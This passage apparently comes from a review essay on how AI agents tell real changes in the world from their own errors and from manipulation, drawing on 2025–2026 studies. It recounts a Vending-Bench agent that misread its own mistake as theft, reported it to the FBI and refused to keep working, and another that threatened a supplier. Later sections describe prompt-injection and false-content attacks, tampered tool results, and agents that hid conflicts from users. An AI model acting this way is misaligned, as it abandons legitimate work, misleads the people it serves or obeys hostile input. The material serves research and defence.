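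Larger models did better, though unevenly. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both always stated the requested year, but the 27B model matched the tense in 53.3% of cases, the highest figure for any model, and the 9B model in only 1.1%.

This evidence applies only partly to a deployed agent. Most of the requested years were decades or centuries away from the training data, while an agent usually has to adjust by a year or two. Choosing a verb is also a very different task from deciding whether to check a fact. But the results suggest that an agent shouldn't rely on an implicit sense of how old its knowledge is. It is safer to write out today's date and the date of the information, then calculate the difference and use that.

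Including a date in the prompt still helps somewhat. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* examined outdated answers and found that putting the date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of cases.

### Searching for the change

An agent looking for a change in the world needs a check whose result would differ depending on whether the change had happened. In the tests by Phukan and colleagues, some failures came from searching for the recent activities of a person who had recently died. These searches often returned appearances from shortly before the death, which suggested that the person was still available. Searching for whether the person has died is a much better check.

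The agent should also look up the history of the fact. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* compares a model's answer with a dated list of everyone who has held a position. If the agent's answer is a past holder who was in office at the date of its information, the world has changed. If that person had already left by then, or never held the position, the agent made an error. A search that returns only the current name can show that the answer is wrong, but not whether the world changed or the agent made an error.

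A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a search would find nine out of ten changes in the post that had a 31% chance of changing hands in 18 months. If it finds none, that chance falls to about 4%. But if the search tool's index is a year old, it covers only the first six of those 18 months. Finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 23%, because most of the possible changes are too recent to be in the index.

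Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, asked agents to fill in missing words in the abstracts of scientific papers, using search tools that covered only the period up to a chosen date. One paper was about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans identified from remains in a Siberian cave. When the search stopped before 2008, the agent found nothing useful and completed the text from what its model had learned in training. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are now old, but newer models can't find pages outside their search tool's coverage either. Relying on training was reasonable for completing an abstract, but it would be a mistake when checking whether the world has changed, because the agent would be checking its belief against the same training that produced it.

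### When a source reports a change

When an agent reads a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, its response should depend on how readily that kind of fact changes. If the passage gives a new team for the baseball player Juan Soto, the agent has reason to accept it, since players change teams. But a birthplace can't change, so if the passage gives a different one for Soto, either the agent or the passage is wrong.

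In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether language models reason this way. Their benchmark, WikiRecentChanges, has 2,381 stable facts, such as birthplaces and native languages, and 2,350 facts that changed in 2025, such as teams and offices. They paired each fact with a true passage and a false one of similar style and length. For Soto, the true passage had him joining the New York Mets and the false one the San Diego Padres. The researchers told each model to assess the passage critically and not to use it just because it was there. Nearly all the models had knowledge cutoffs before 2025.

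| Model | Changed fact, true passage: right answer | Changed fact, false passage: false answer | Stable fact, false passage: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5% | 86.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
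| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 44.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 60.6% | 57.8% |

The models' answers mostly followed the text they were given, including false statements about facts that cannot change. GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer to questions about such facts least often, but still did so 57.8% of the time. On questions it had answered correctly without a passage, it switched to the false answer in 43% of cases when given a false passage.

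Wallat and colleagues then examined the reasoning that some models write out before answering. In 79.0% of a sample of 1,000 cases where a false passage contradicted a stable fact, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered whether the fact could change, but the model used this to decide in only 3.5%. Qwen-3-8B mostly failed earlier, detecting a conflict with its own knowledge in only 16.8% of cases, although its knowledge included the right answer in half of them.

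When told to consider the date, their knowledge cutoff and whether the fact changes over time, the models reasoned much more about change. On changed facts with true passages, the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-120B settled the conflict by such reasoning rose from 20% to 61%, but its right answers rose only from 63.7% to 74.5%. For the DeepSeek model, such reasoning became about nine times as common, while right answers fell from 83.2% to 79.5%. On stable facts with false passages, GPT-OSS-120B did no better with these instructions. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning often has little influence on the answer.

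Better reasoning about change would not solve the problem of false updates to changeable facts. Soto could have joined the Padres, so an agent that knows players change teams has the same good reason to accept the false passage as the true one. Wallat and colleagues exclude these cases from their main analysis for this reason, but report the results in an appendix. With the added instruction, GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer in 74.1% of these cases, up from 60.6%, and accepted true updates almost equally often, at 74.5%. GPT-OSS-20B's acceptance rate rose by 20 percentage points for true updates and 24 for false ones.

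An agent should use how often a kind of fact changes to set its prior probability that the fact has changed. If that kind of fact never changes, the agent can rule out a change in the world, but frequent change only makes one more plausible. A forger can exploit this by lying about things that often change, such as bank accounts. To tell a true update from a false one, the agent needs other evidence, such as an announcement on the new team's own website. The models in this experiment had one passage and no search tool, so the results show how they judge a report, not how well they could have investigated it.

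### Changes during a task

The world can also change while the agent is working. An agent that takes notes to avoid repeating its observations may then act on outdated notes, even when the current facts are available to it.

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied this with a simple game. The agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid of ice to reach a goal, and dies if it steps into a hole. It has a note for each square saying whether the square is safe. Some squares then switch between ice and hole, either in clusters before the agent sets off or a few at a time along the way. At every step the agent receives a correct description of the whole grid, so it doesn't need its notes. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent died.

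| Model | Change before the start: no notes | Old notes | Checked notes | Change on the way: no notes | Old notes | Checked notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 74.4 | 31.6 | 36.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 42.8 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the agent died more often with outdated notes than with none. When GPT-4o died with outdated notes, it had taken 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 in its successful games. This is consistent with the agent walking straight into a hole that its notes described as ice.

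To check the notes, the model first compared them with the current grid, ten at a time, and discarded those that no longer matched. It repeated the comparison each time the grid changed along the way. This removed much of the harm, but not all. The remaining problem was choosing a good move. Giving GPT-4o a perfect list of the outdated notes brought no detectable further improvement, and Sun and Zhang found that agents still stepped into holes after discarding the notes that marked those holes as safe.

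The check also depends on the agent reading the scene correctly. When Sun and Zhang showed the same grids as pictures, GLM-5.1 marked notes as outdated 4.5% of the time when a safe square had become a hole, and 5.0% of the time when the square was still safe. The rates were so close that the check gave almost no information about whether a square had changed. GLM-5.1 still gave confident reasons, often describing squares that weren't in the picture.

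An agent's memory can still be useful even after something has changed. *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that looked for items in a simulated warehouse using records of earlier successful trips, before and after a passage used on those trips was blocked. With the most effective form of memory, which retrieved recorded moves from places that looked like the agent's current view, success fell from 66% to 37%. With a fuller record of whole trips, it fell from 48% to 28%, and with no record, from 22% to 10%. The records still correctly showed where the items were, which helped because the agent could see only what was ahead. The agent in the ice game could already see the entire grid, so its notes gave it no new information.

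The warehouse agents usually failed to recover after trying to enter the blocked passage. They succeeded in no more than about 30% of these runs, whichever form of memory they used. Recovery was probably harder because they could not revise their stored records during a run. Tang and colleagues suggest separating what is still valid, such as item locations, from the outdated route, and using feedback to revise only the route.

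An agent may also be unsure whether a remembered fact is outdated. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes a robot that stops navigating toward a remembered object after repeated inspections fail to find it, but keeps the memory. The object may still be there, hidden from where the robot is, and a later view could confirm the memory. The robot avoids wasting time on a doubtful memory without deciding that it is false.

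### Revising what depended on the old fact

Once the agent has confirmed a change, it has to revise the conclusions it drew from the old fact. If a user moves to another city, the agent should reconsider the restaurants it planned to recommend and its assumptions about the user's commute. *PACMI* (2026), a system for managing an agent's memories, records which memories depend on which others, so that a change to one prompts a review of those that depend on it. It keeps outdated memories as history, since they may still be true of the past. The tests used dependency chains only two links long, so they don't show how well the method handles longer ones.

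An agent can recognize that a memory is outdated and still use it. Models sometimes did this in *STALE* (2026), which tested them on 400 scenarios where new information implicitly conflicts with a stored memory. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true, and they had particular trouble when one change made other memories outdated too.

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models carry a new fact through several steps of reasoning. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions each on Wikipedia facts, programming and mathematics. One question asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, which a model will probably get wrong if it relies on outdated information about who holds the office. The researchers first identified which necessary facts each model lacked, then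 supplied those facts and asked the question again. They counted an answer as a full success only if it was right and the reasoning agreed with every necessary fact. This guards against lucky answers, such as when the old and new prime ministers' spouses were born in the same city.

The results varied greatly by model and subject. Supplying the missing facts raised GPT-4.1-mini's full successes from 22.9% to 70.8% on Wikipedia questions, but only from 79.3% to 86.4% in mathematics and from 35.9% to 36.8% in programming. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose only from 12.5% to 13.1% on Wikipedia questions. Extra facts could also lower scores. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 83.6% on Wikipedia questions when given only the facts it needed, but 22.2% when these were mixed with the missing facts for all 500 questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 70.8% either way. These models are all small or older, so current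 agents may not fail to the same extent.

Feng and colleagues found that one missed fact often spoiled the reasoning steps after it. Depending on the subject, 7.9% to 14.6% of the facts were the first in their chain that a model failed to use, and another 7.6% to 32.2% were missed after an earlier failure. An agent that corrects a fact should therefore redo its reasoning from the first step that depends on it, because editing only the final answer could leave other errors in place.

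The agent can use the date of the change to work out which past actions it needs to check. If the supplier moved its account on June 1, the agent should trace any payment it has sent to the old account since then, but it doesn't need to correct earlier payments. It should keep the old account number on file, because it may have to trace a refund or explain a past payment.

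## Checking whether the agent is mistaken

If an agent finds no sign of a change in the world, it may have made a mistake. This is often the easiest explanation to check, because much of the evidence is already in the agent's context, files and logs.

### Kinds of own error

Errors leave different traces depending on how they arose, so the agent can look for each trace in turn.

| Kind of error | Example | Trace |
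|---|---|---|
| False memory from training | The agent recalls an address that the supplier never had | Nothing in the context or files supports the belief |
| Misread tool result | The agent takes the account number from the wrong line | The raw output differs from the agent's description of it |
| Wrong inference early in the task | The agent treats two suppliers with similar names as one company | The evidence is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it |
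| Bad note carried forward | The agent saves an account number with two digits swapped | The note differs from the document it came from |
| Lossy summary | The agent's summary omits the rule that a manager must approve new accounts | The original messages contain something that the summary lacks |

Some of these errors look alike from the outside. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, distinguishes an agent that forgets what it did from one that invents a state of affairs or guesses without checking. The log should still show an action the agent forgot, but not one it invented. The benchmark also has a category for agents that ignore contradictory error messages and persist with a failing approach.

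An agent's notes can fail in several ways too. *MemTrace* (2026) distinguishes information that the agent never saved, damaged during an update, deleted, failed to retrieve, or retrieved but used wrongly. The repair depends on which of these happened. If the agent failed to retrieve a correct note, rewriting the note could introduce a new error.

Summaries are a particular problem for agents that work for hours. These agents produce more text than fits in the context, so the software that runs them replaces the older text with a summary, a step called *compaction*. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compaction discards exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions to rules first. An agent often needs those details to explain a surprise. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) adds that after compaction, an agent can't tell its own plan from a fact that it observed. "New account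 confirmed with supplier" might mean that the agent called the supplier or only that it planned to. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such errors from the summary alone, so the agent needs access to the original history.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what agents lose when their context is summarized. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, which existed only in their context. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. But summarizing more often made little difference to the scores of the two models with the largest contexts, probably because the agents could reread their work on disk. Summaries of real sessions between programmers and agents also dropped instructions about how to work,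 or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

Having the facts in a summary may not be enough. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents working from a summary were worse at recognizing that they had finished a task.

### How one wrong assumption became a report to the FBI

The best-known example of an agent compounding its own error comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email, and used a second agent to fill the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but its shortest run collapsed after about 18 simulated days.

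A supplier emailed the agent an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods were due later that day, so the second agent reported errors. The agent also believed that the business would end after ten days without sales, when it would actually end after ten consecutive days of failing to pay the fee. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives about a "critical system failure", and announced that the business had closed.

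When the $2 fee continued, the agent called it unauthorized and emailed the FBI's internet crime center to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It then refused to keep running the machine because it considered the fee a police matter.

A simple check could have exposed the error at each step. Backlund and Petersson suggest waiting for the email that announces a delivery or checking the inventory later. The other checks in this table follow from the rules of the simulation.

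| What the agent concluded | What had happened | A check that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| The goods have arrived | The expected date had arrived | Look in the inventory |
| The system has failed | The goods were still on their way | Reread the supplier's email and try again later |
| Ten days without sales will end the business | Only ten days of unpaid fees would end it | Reread the rule and check the balance |
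| The business has closed | The agent had sent emails announcing its closure | Look for any confirmation other than its own emails |
| Someone is stealing $2 a day | The usual fee was due | Compare the charge with those from before the supposed closure |

The agent calculated that the thief had taken $24 and that $476 was still at risk. The $476 was enough to pay the fee for another 238 days, so the business was in no immediate danger of failing.

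The report to the FBI was less strange given what the agent already believed. If the business had closed, a continuing charge would have been suspicious, so checking only the agent's latest conclusion would not have helped much. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) advises models that analyze failed runs to look for the first failure and treat the final error as a symptom. Here the agent first failed when it treated an expected arrival date as an actual arrival, and it later attributed its own error to manipulation.

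Other models made the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its order arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It threatened the supplier with legal action in daily emails and eventually gave it one second to comply. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but recovered after it noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its attempt to stock the machine. Backlund and Petersson found little relation between when a model's memory filled up and when its sales stopped, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the failures.

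These are old models, and later ones have taken on harder work. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor test that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and deliveries that come late or never, so an agent can't assume that a missing delivery is its own mistake. According to AI Engineer's *Vending-Bench* (2026), an account of a talk by Petersson, his company decided vending machines were too easy and put agents in charge of a real café in Stockholm.

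The café's agent, running on GPT-5.5, still made a basic error of inference. When asked to justify the opening hours, it concluded that they were the best ones because nobody bought anything outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. The agent could have caught the error by asking whether its records would have been different if customers had wanted to come earlier.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested agents on running a simulated software company for 500 days while customers' preferences, competitors and the economy changed. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished their best runs with more than the $1 million they started with, and none matched a program that followed fixed rules. Success depends on many skills, so the results don't show how much of the shortfall came from agents failing to notice their own errors.

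### The order of checks

An agent should start with the checks that cost least and that could make the others unnecessary. For the invoice with the unexpected account number, a sensible order is:

1. **Reread the raw observation.** The agent opens the invoice again and reads the number from the document itself, not from its own description. If it took the number from the wrong line, there may be nothing left to explain.
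2. **Trace the belief to its source.** The number on file may come from a signed contract, a clerk's entry, the agent's own note or a summary. The agent compares it with the earliest source it can find. If it can find none, the belief may be a false memory, and the agent should look the fact up.
3. **Recompute.** The agent repeats the calculations and inferences that led to the belief, starting from the sources. Some account numbers make part of this easy. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits that depend on the rest, so a single mistyped digit makes the number invalid.
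4. **Consult the logs.** Records of past actions show what the agent did, as opposed to what it planned to do. The agent should also check the payment history, as in the earlier example, and the file's history, which shows who last changed the number.

When the agent finds an error, it should correct the earliest one and redo everything that depended on it.

If the agent finds nothing, an error of its own is less likely but still possible. In the invoice example, the probability of such an error was 17% given only the mismatch. If these checks would reveal four out of five such errors and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 4%. The remaining errors are mainly ones that leave no discrepancy to find, such as a wrong number in the contract itself.

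### When asking the same model again adds little

An agent could also check a conclusion by asking its model the question again. This works well for random errors, because a second one would probably give a different answer, but it works badly if the cause of the error is still there, such as a false fact the model learned in training or a misleading summary in its context.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how often two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. Two Qwen3 models answered the same problems eight times each, with and without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning made identical wrong answers more likely in all ten comparisons. On difficult science questions with four options, the chance rose from 61% to 74% for the larger model. It would be 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly. On competition mathematics,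 where the answer can be any number, the chance rose from 10% to 19%.

Agreement between repeated answers is therefore weaker evidence when there are few possible answers, as when the agent chooses among three causes of a surprise. Suppose a model repeats its right answers 95% of the time and its wrong answers 75% of the time. If the agent was 50% sure of an answer, getting the same one again should make it only 56% sure. A different answer would be more informative, because at least one of the two must be wrong.

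In Althoubi's tests, reasoning made errors more consistent but also rarer. The share of problems on which a model got fewer than half of its attempts right fell by a factor of 2.7, so the greater consistency doesn't mean that reasoning makes models less reliable overall.

Asking a model to judge its answer instead of producing it again has a similar weakness. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a fresh context and without knowing which model had given the answer. They still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that repeated rounds of self-checking and correction usually spoiled more answers than they fixed.

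A second check is more useful if the agent uses new evidence, such as the original document or the result of a different tool. Giving the raw evidence to a fresh copy of the model removes the influence of the earlier reasoning, but the copy still has any false information the model learned in training.

### Measuring whether confidence is justified

An agent can't run every check on every belief, so it needs to know which beliefs are doubtful. Its stated confidence can help it decide what to check if that confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. For example, if a calibrated agent says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred statements, roughly 80 of them should be true.

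The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the average gap. To calculate it, one groups statements by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right statements in each group, and weights each difference by the group's size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of statements in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)² over all statements, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the statement was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

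Suppose three agents each make ten statements about whether deliveries have arrived, and each is right six times.

| Agent | Stated confidence and results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for five statements (three right), 60% for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% for all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| C | 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

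Agent A is overconfident by 30 points in half of its statements, so its ECE is 15 points. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which deliveries to check. Agent C is also perfectly calibrated, and it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which the Brier score rewards. AUROC, in the last column, measures only how well confidence separates right statements from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right statement received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

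Both abilities are weak in the middle of long tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time, for an ECE of 0.46. At the end, average confidence was 65% and the ECE was still 0.34.

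The agents became much better at telling success from failure by the end of a run, with the AUROC of their stated confidence rising from about 0.60 at the halfway point to 0.85 on completion. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, so an agent's confidence at the halfway point often concerned a line of search it later abandoned. In programming tasks, where early actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less often, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

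For research tasks, Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this produced more right answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence fell. This approach suits work that an agent can repeat without harm. But an agent about to make an irreversible payment has to check before it acts, even if its confidence is unreliable at that stage.

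Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily improve calibration. Althoubi cites one study in which step-by-step reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, and another in which models trained to reason became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. Training can help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding confidence that matched the eventual outcome cut an agent's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12.

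### Confidence in a changed world

Good calibration on quiz questions may not carry over to questions about a world that has changed. Quiz answers are usually the ones that were right when the quiz was written. A model can learn from its training data which of those answers it knows well, but changes after that data ends don't affect what it learned.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final could reasonably have been almost certain that Argentina were champions, and without new information it would be just as certain afterwards.

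The effect on calibration can be large. Suppose a model is 90% sure who holds each of many public posts, and at its knowledge cutoff it is right on 90% of them. If 31% of the posts have changed hands 18 months later, as in the earlier example, the model will be right on only 62%. An agent should therefore multiply its confidence in a remembered fact by the chance that the fact has not changed since the cutoff.

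A model may give the old answer even when the newer fact is in its context. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a statement that contradicted what they had learned, such as a false capital city, and then asked about it. Larger models tended to give their memorized answer more often. Rewording the question could by itself change how often a model did this by tens of percentage points. The models had no more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current ones, but the results do show that a calibration test with one wording may not predict how a model will behave with another.

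### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

An agent that notices a contradiction still has to act on it and, if it can't resolve it, tell the user. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, measured these steps separately:

- **Identify** measures whether the agent recognizes a specific conflict or gap before its final answer. The score (F1) falls if the agent misses conflicts or reports them where there are none.
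- **Solve** is the share of recognized gaps after which the agent makes a new tool call, avoids repeating identical calls, and finishes the task. It measures the attempt, not whether the answer is right.
- **Escalate** is the share of wrong answers on conflict questions in which the final message tells the user about a specific uncertainty.

The researchers tested five combinations of agent software and model. In one setting, they gave the agent a question and two contradictory passages. The control used the same question with two passages that agreed. In another setting, they chose research questions that the model confidently answered wrong from memory, so that a conflict could arise as the agent searched. This comparison is weaker because the controls were different questions, which may have been easier or harder.

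Contradictory passages lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points for every combination of agent and model tested. An agent running on GPT-5 fell from 58.4% to 3.2%. On the research questions, some agents noticed conflicts without reporting them. In a test of difficult web searches, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% on Identify and answered 55.2% of the conflict questions correctly. None of its wrong answers included a warning about a specific uncertainty. Across the tests, the more accurate combinations tended to score lower on Solve and Escalate.

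To see when agents lost track of conflicts, Sun and colleagues checked where agents mentioned the right answer in runs that ended with a wrong one. These mentions were most common in the first tenth of the run and then fell sharply. Together with the low Escalate scores, this suggests that agents often come across a conflict early and drop it later. The evidence is indirect, because an agent can mention the right answer without recognizing that it contradicts another belief.

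The researchers then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions. It told them to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name what disagreed with what, and include any remaining uncertainty in the final answer. The agents still had to give an answer. The table shows the results for the conflict questions in MoNaCo, a test that requires combining facts from many documents.

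| Model | Escalate: before | Escalate: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

The models could evidently express uncertainty when told to, but they gave fewer right answers. In the web-search test, though, the instruction raised Claude Code's Escalate score only from zero to 3.9%. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the differences in results between the original and new instructions were statistically significant, and some results in another of their tests rest on only 11 conflict questions. A GPT-5 judge assigned the Identify and Escalate labels, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 70% of the time.

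Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. These tests give no credit for a warning, but a company would probably rather hear that two account numbers disagree than have the agent choose one and pay. Sun and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, giving agents an explicit way to abstain or escalate, so that conflicts they notice during a task are reported in the final answer.

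## Checking whether someone is manipulating the agent

If the agent finds no sign that the world has changed and no error in its own records, somebody may have produced what it observed to mislead it. An agent that asks only whether it can trust a message confuses whether the message is true with whether its author has the right to direct the agent.

### Truth and authority

An agent can refuse a planted instruction simply because its source has no authority to give it. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to skip the manager's approval. Suppliers don't set the company's approval rules, so the agent should ignore the instruction even if the invoice is genuine and the money is due. It doesn't need to find out who wrote the instruction or why.

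When a thief forges a supplier's account number, the only question is whether the account really belongs to the supplier. The company has already told the agent to pay this supplier, so the thief can redirect the money without giving the agent any orders, just by changing its belief about where the supplier banks.

An agent can refuse an instruction in a document and still use the rest of the document. Invoices often contain ordinary requests such as "please pay within 30 days", and an agent that treated these as attacks couldn't pay legitimate invoices. It can read such a request as information about what the supplier wants, then follow the company's rules on whether to comply. A request to skip approval is more suspicious, because honest suppliers hardly ever make one. The agent should ignore that request and recheck the invoice's other details.

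The two questions are hardest to separate when a message is about authority. "From today, Ms. Ortiz approves new accounts" is a factual claim, but if true, it changes whose instructions count. The agent has to check it with someone who already had the power to appoint her.

### How well agents refuse planted instructions

Developers have made a lot of progress in defending agents against planted instructions. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack agents with prompt injections, and builds a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, where success meant a harmful action such as leaking private data or sending money. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0% of the time. The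 15-attempt figure was 6.5% for the earlier Fable 5. Among other developers' models, the best was at 9.2% and most were between 24% and 53%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released two days later, reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a similar set of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside material.

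A determined attacker would probably do better than these figures. The benchmark reuses attacks written against other models, and Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. Attackers can also send the same email to many agents. If a thousand agents receive it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect one success.

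How easily an agent can be manipulated also depends on its setting. A series of 15 attempts to manipulate Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen, and never when it called tools directly. VentureBeat reported a much wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

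OpenAI also tested whether agents obey other agents. It gave an agent a browsing task with no internet access but a simulated message board, where earlier posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

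Agents may still accept a stranger's claim of authority. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 resisted planted instructions better than Opus 5, so the two skills don't necessarily improve together. Accepting unverifiable claims matters because the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a plausible story persuades the victim to help, according to OpenAI guidance from March 2026 as reported by Penligent, a security company.

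### False content without an instruction

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two offers that a dishonest ticket seller might put on a website. Both give a price of £100. The first tells the reader to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones, and the second promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A model trained to spot instructions in web pages can catch the first offer. The second contains no instructions, and if the promise were true, buying the ticket would be the right decision. An agent looking for a cheap ticket therefore chooses the dishonest seller without being told to.

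No defence that looks only at the wording can solve this problem, because an honest seller could make the same promise in the same words. An agent also can't simply refuse to be persuaded, since it searches the web in order to learn things it didn't know. Schlichtkrull proposes borrowing from automated fact-checking, a field that builds programs to imitate the work of professional fact-checkers. The agent would take five steps:

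1. Choose which claims to check, given the stakes and how certain it already is.
2. Look for evidence outside the document. Earlier fact-checks are especially useful because false claims tend to recur.
3. Investigate the source, including who is behind it and how reliable it has been.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a rule for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Tell the user which sources it believed and why.

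Fact-checkers don't cover individual suppliers' bank accounts, so an agent paying invoices would have to look for evidence in the company's own records and ask the supplier.

To test the idea, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 misleading documents about charities, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Each model acted as a research agent and decided whether to include each document in a summary for its user. In further runs, the model also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows how often models passed the documents on.

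| Information given | Average of 19 models | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | 88% | 61.7% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| With a fact-check | 39% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 76.7% |
| With a warning about the source | 15% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 38.3% |
| With both | 5% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 31.7% |

The warning about the source helped more than the refutation, which suggests that an agent with time for only one check should often find out who is making the claim. Larger models were not consistently more careful than smaller ones.

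The test has two weaknesses. All 60 documents were attacks, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The models also received correct fact-checks and warnings, whereas the best fact-checking systems that Schlichtkrull cites judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. The results show that models can use a good check when given one, but a deployed agent has to produce the check itself.

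### When a tool returns false results

An attacker who can influence a search tool can also corrupt the evidence an agent would use to check a claim. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* using POTEMKIN, a program that intercepts tool results and alters them before the agent reads them.

In one set of experiments, agents judged whether 150 claims were true, using searches that returned ten passages. The researchers made one, three or five of those passages false. They then measured the drift rate, the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.

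| Agent's model | No false passages | 10% false | 30% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
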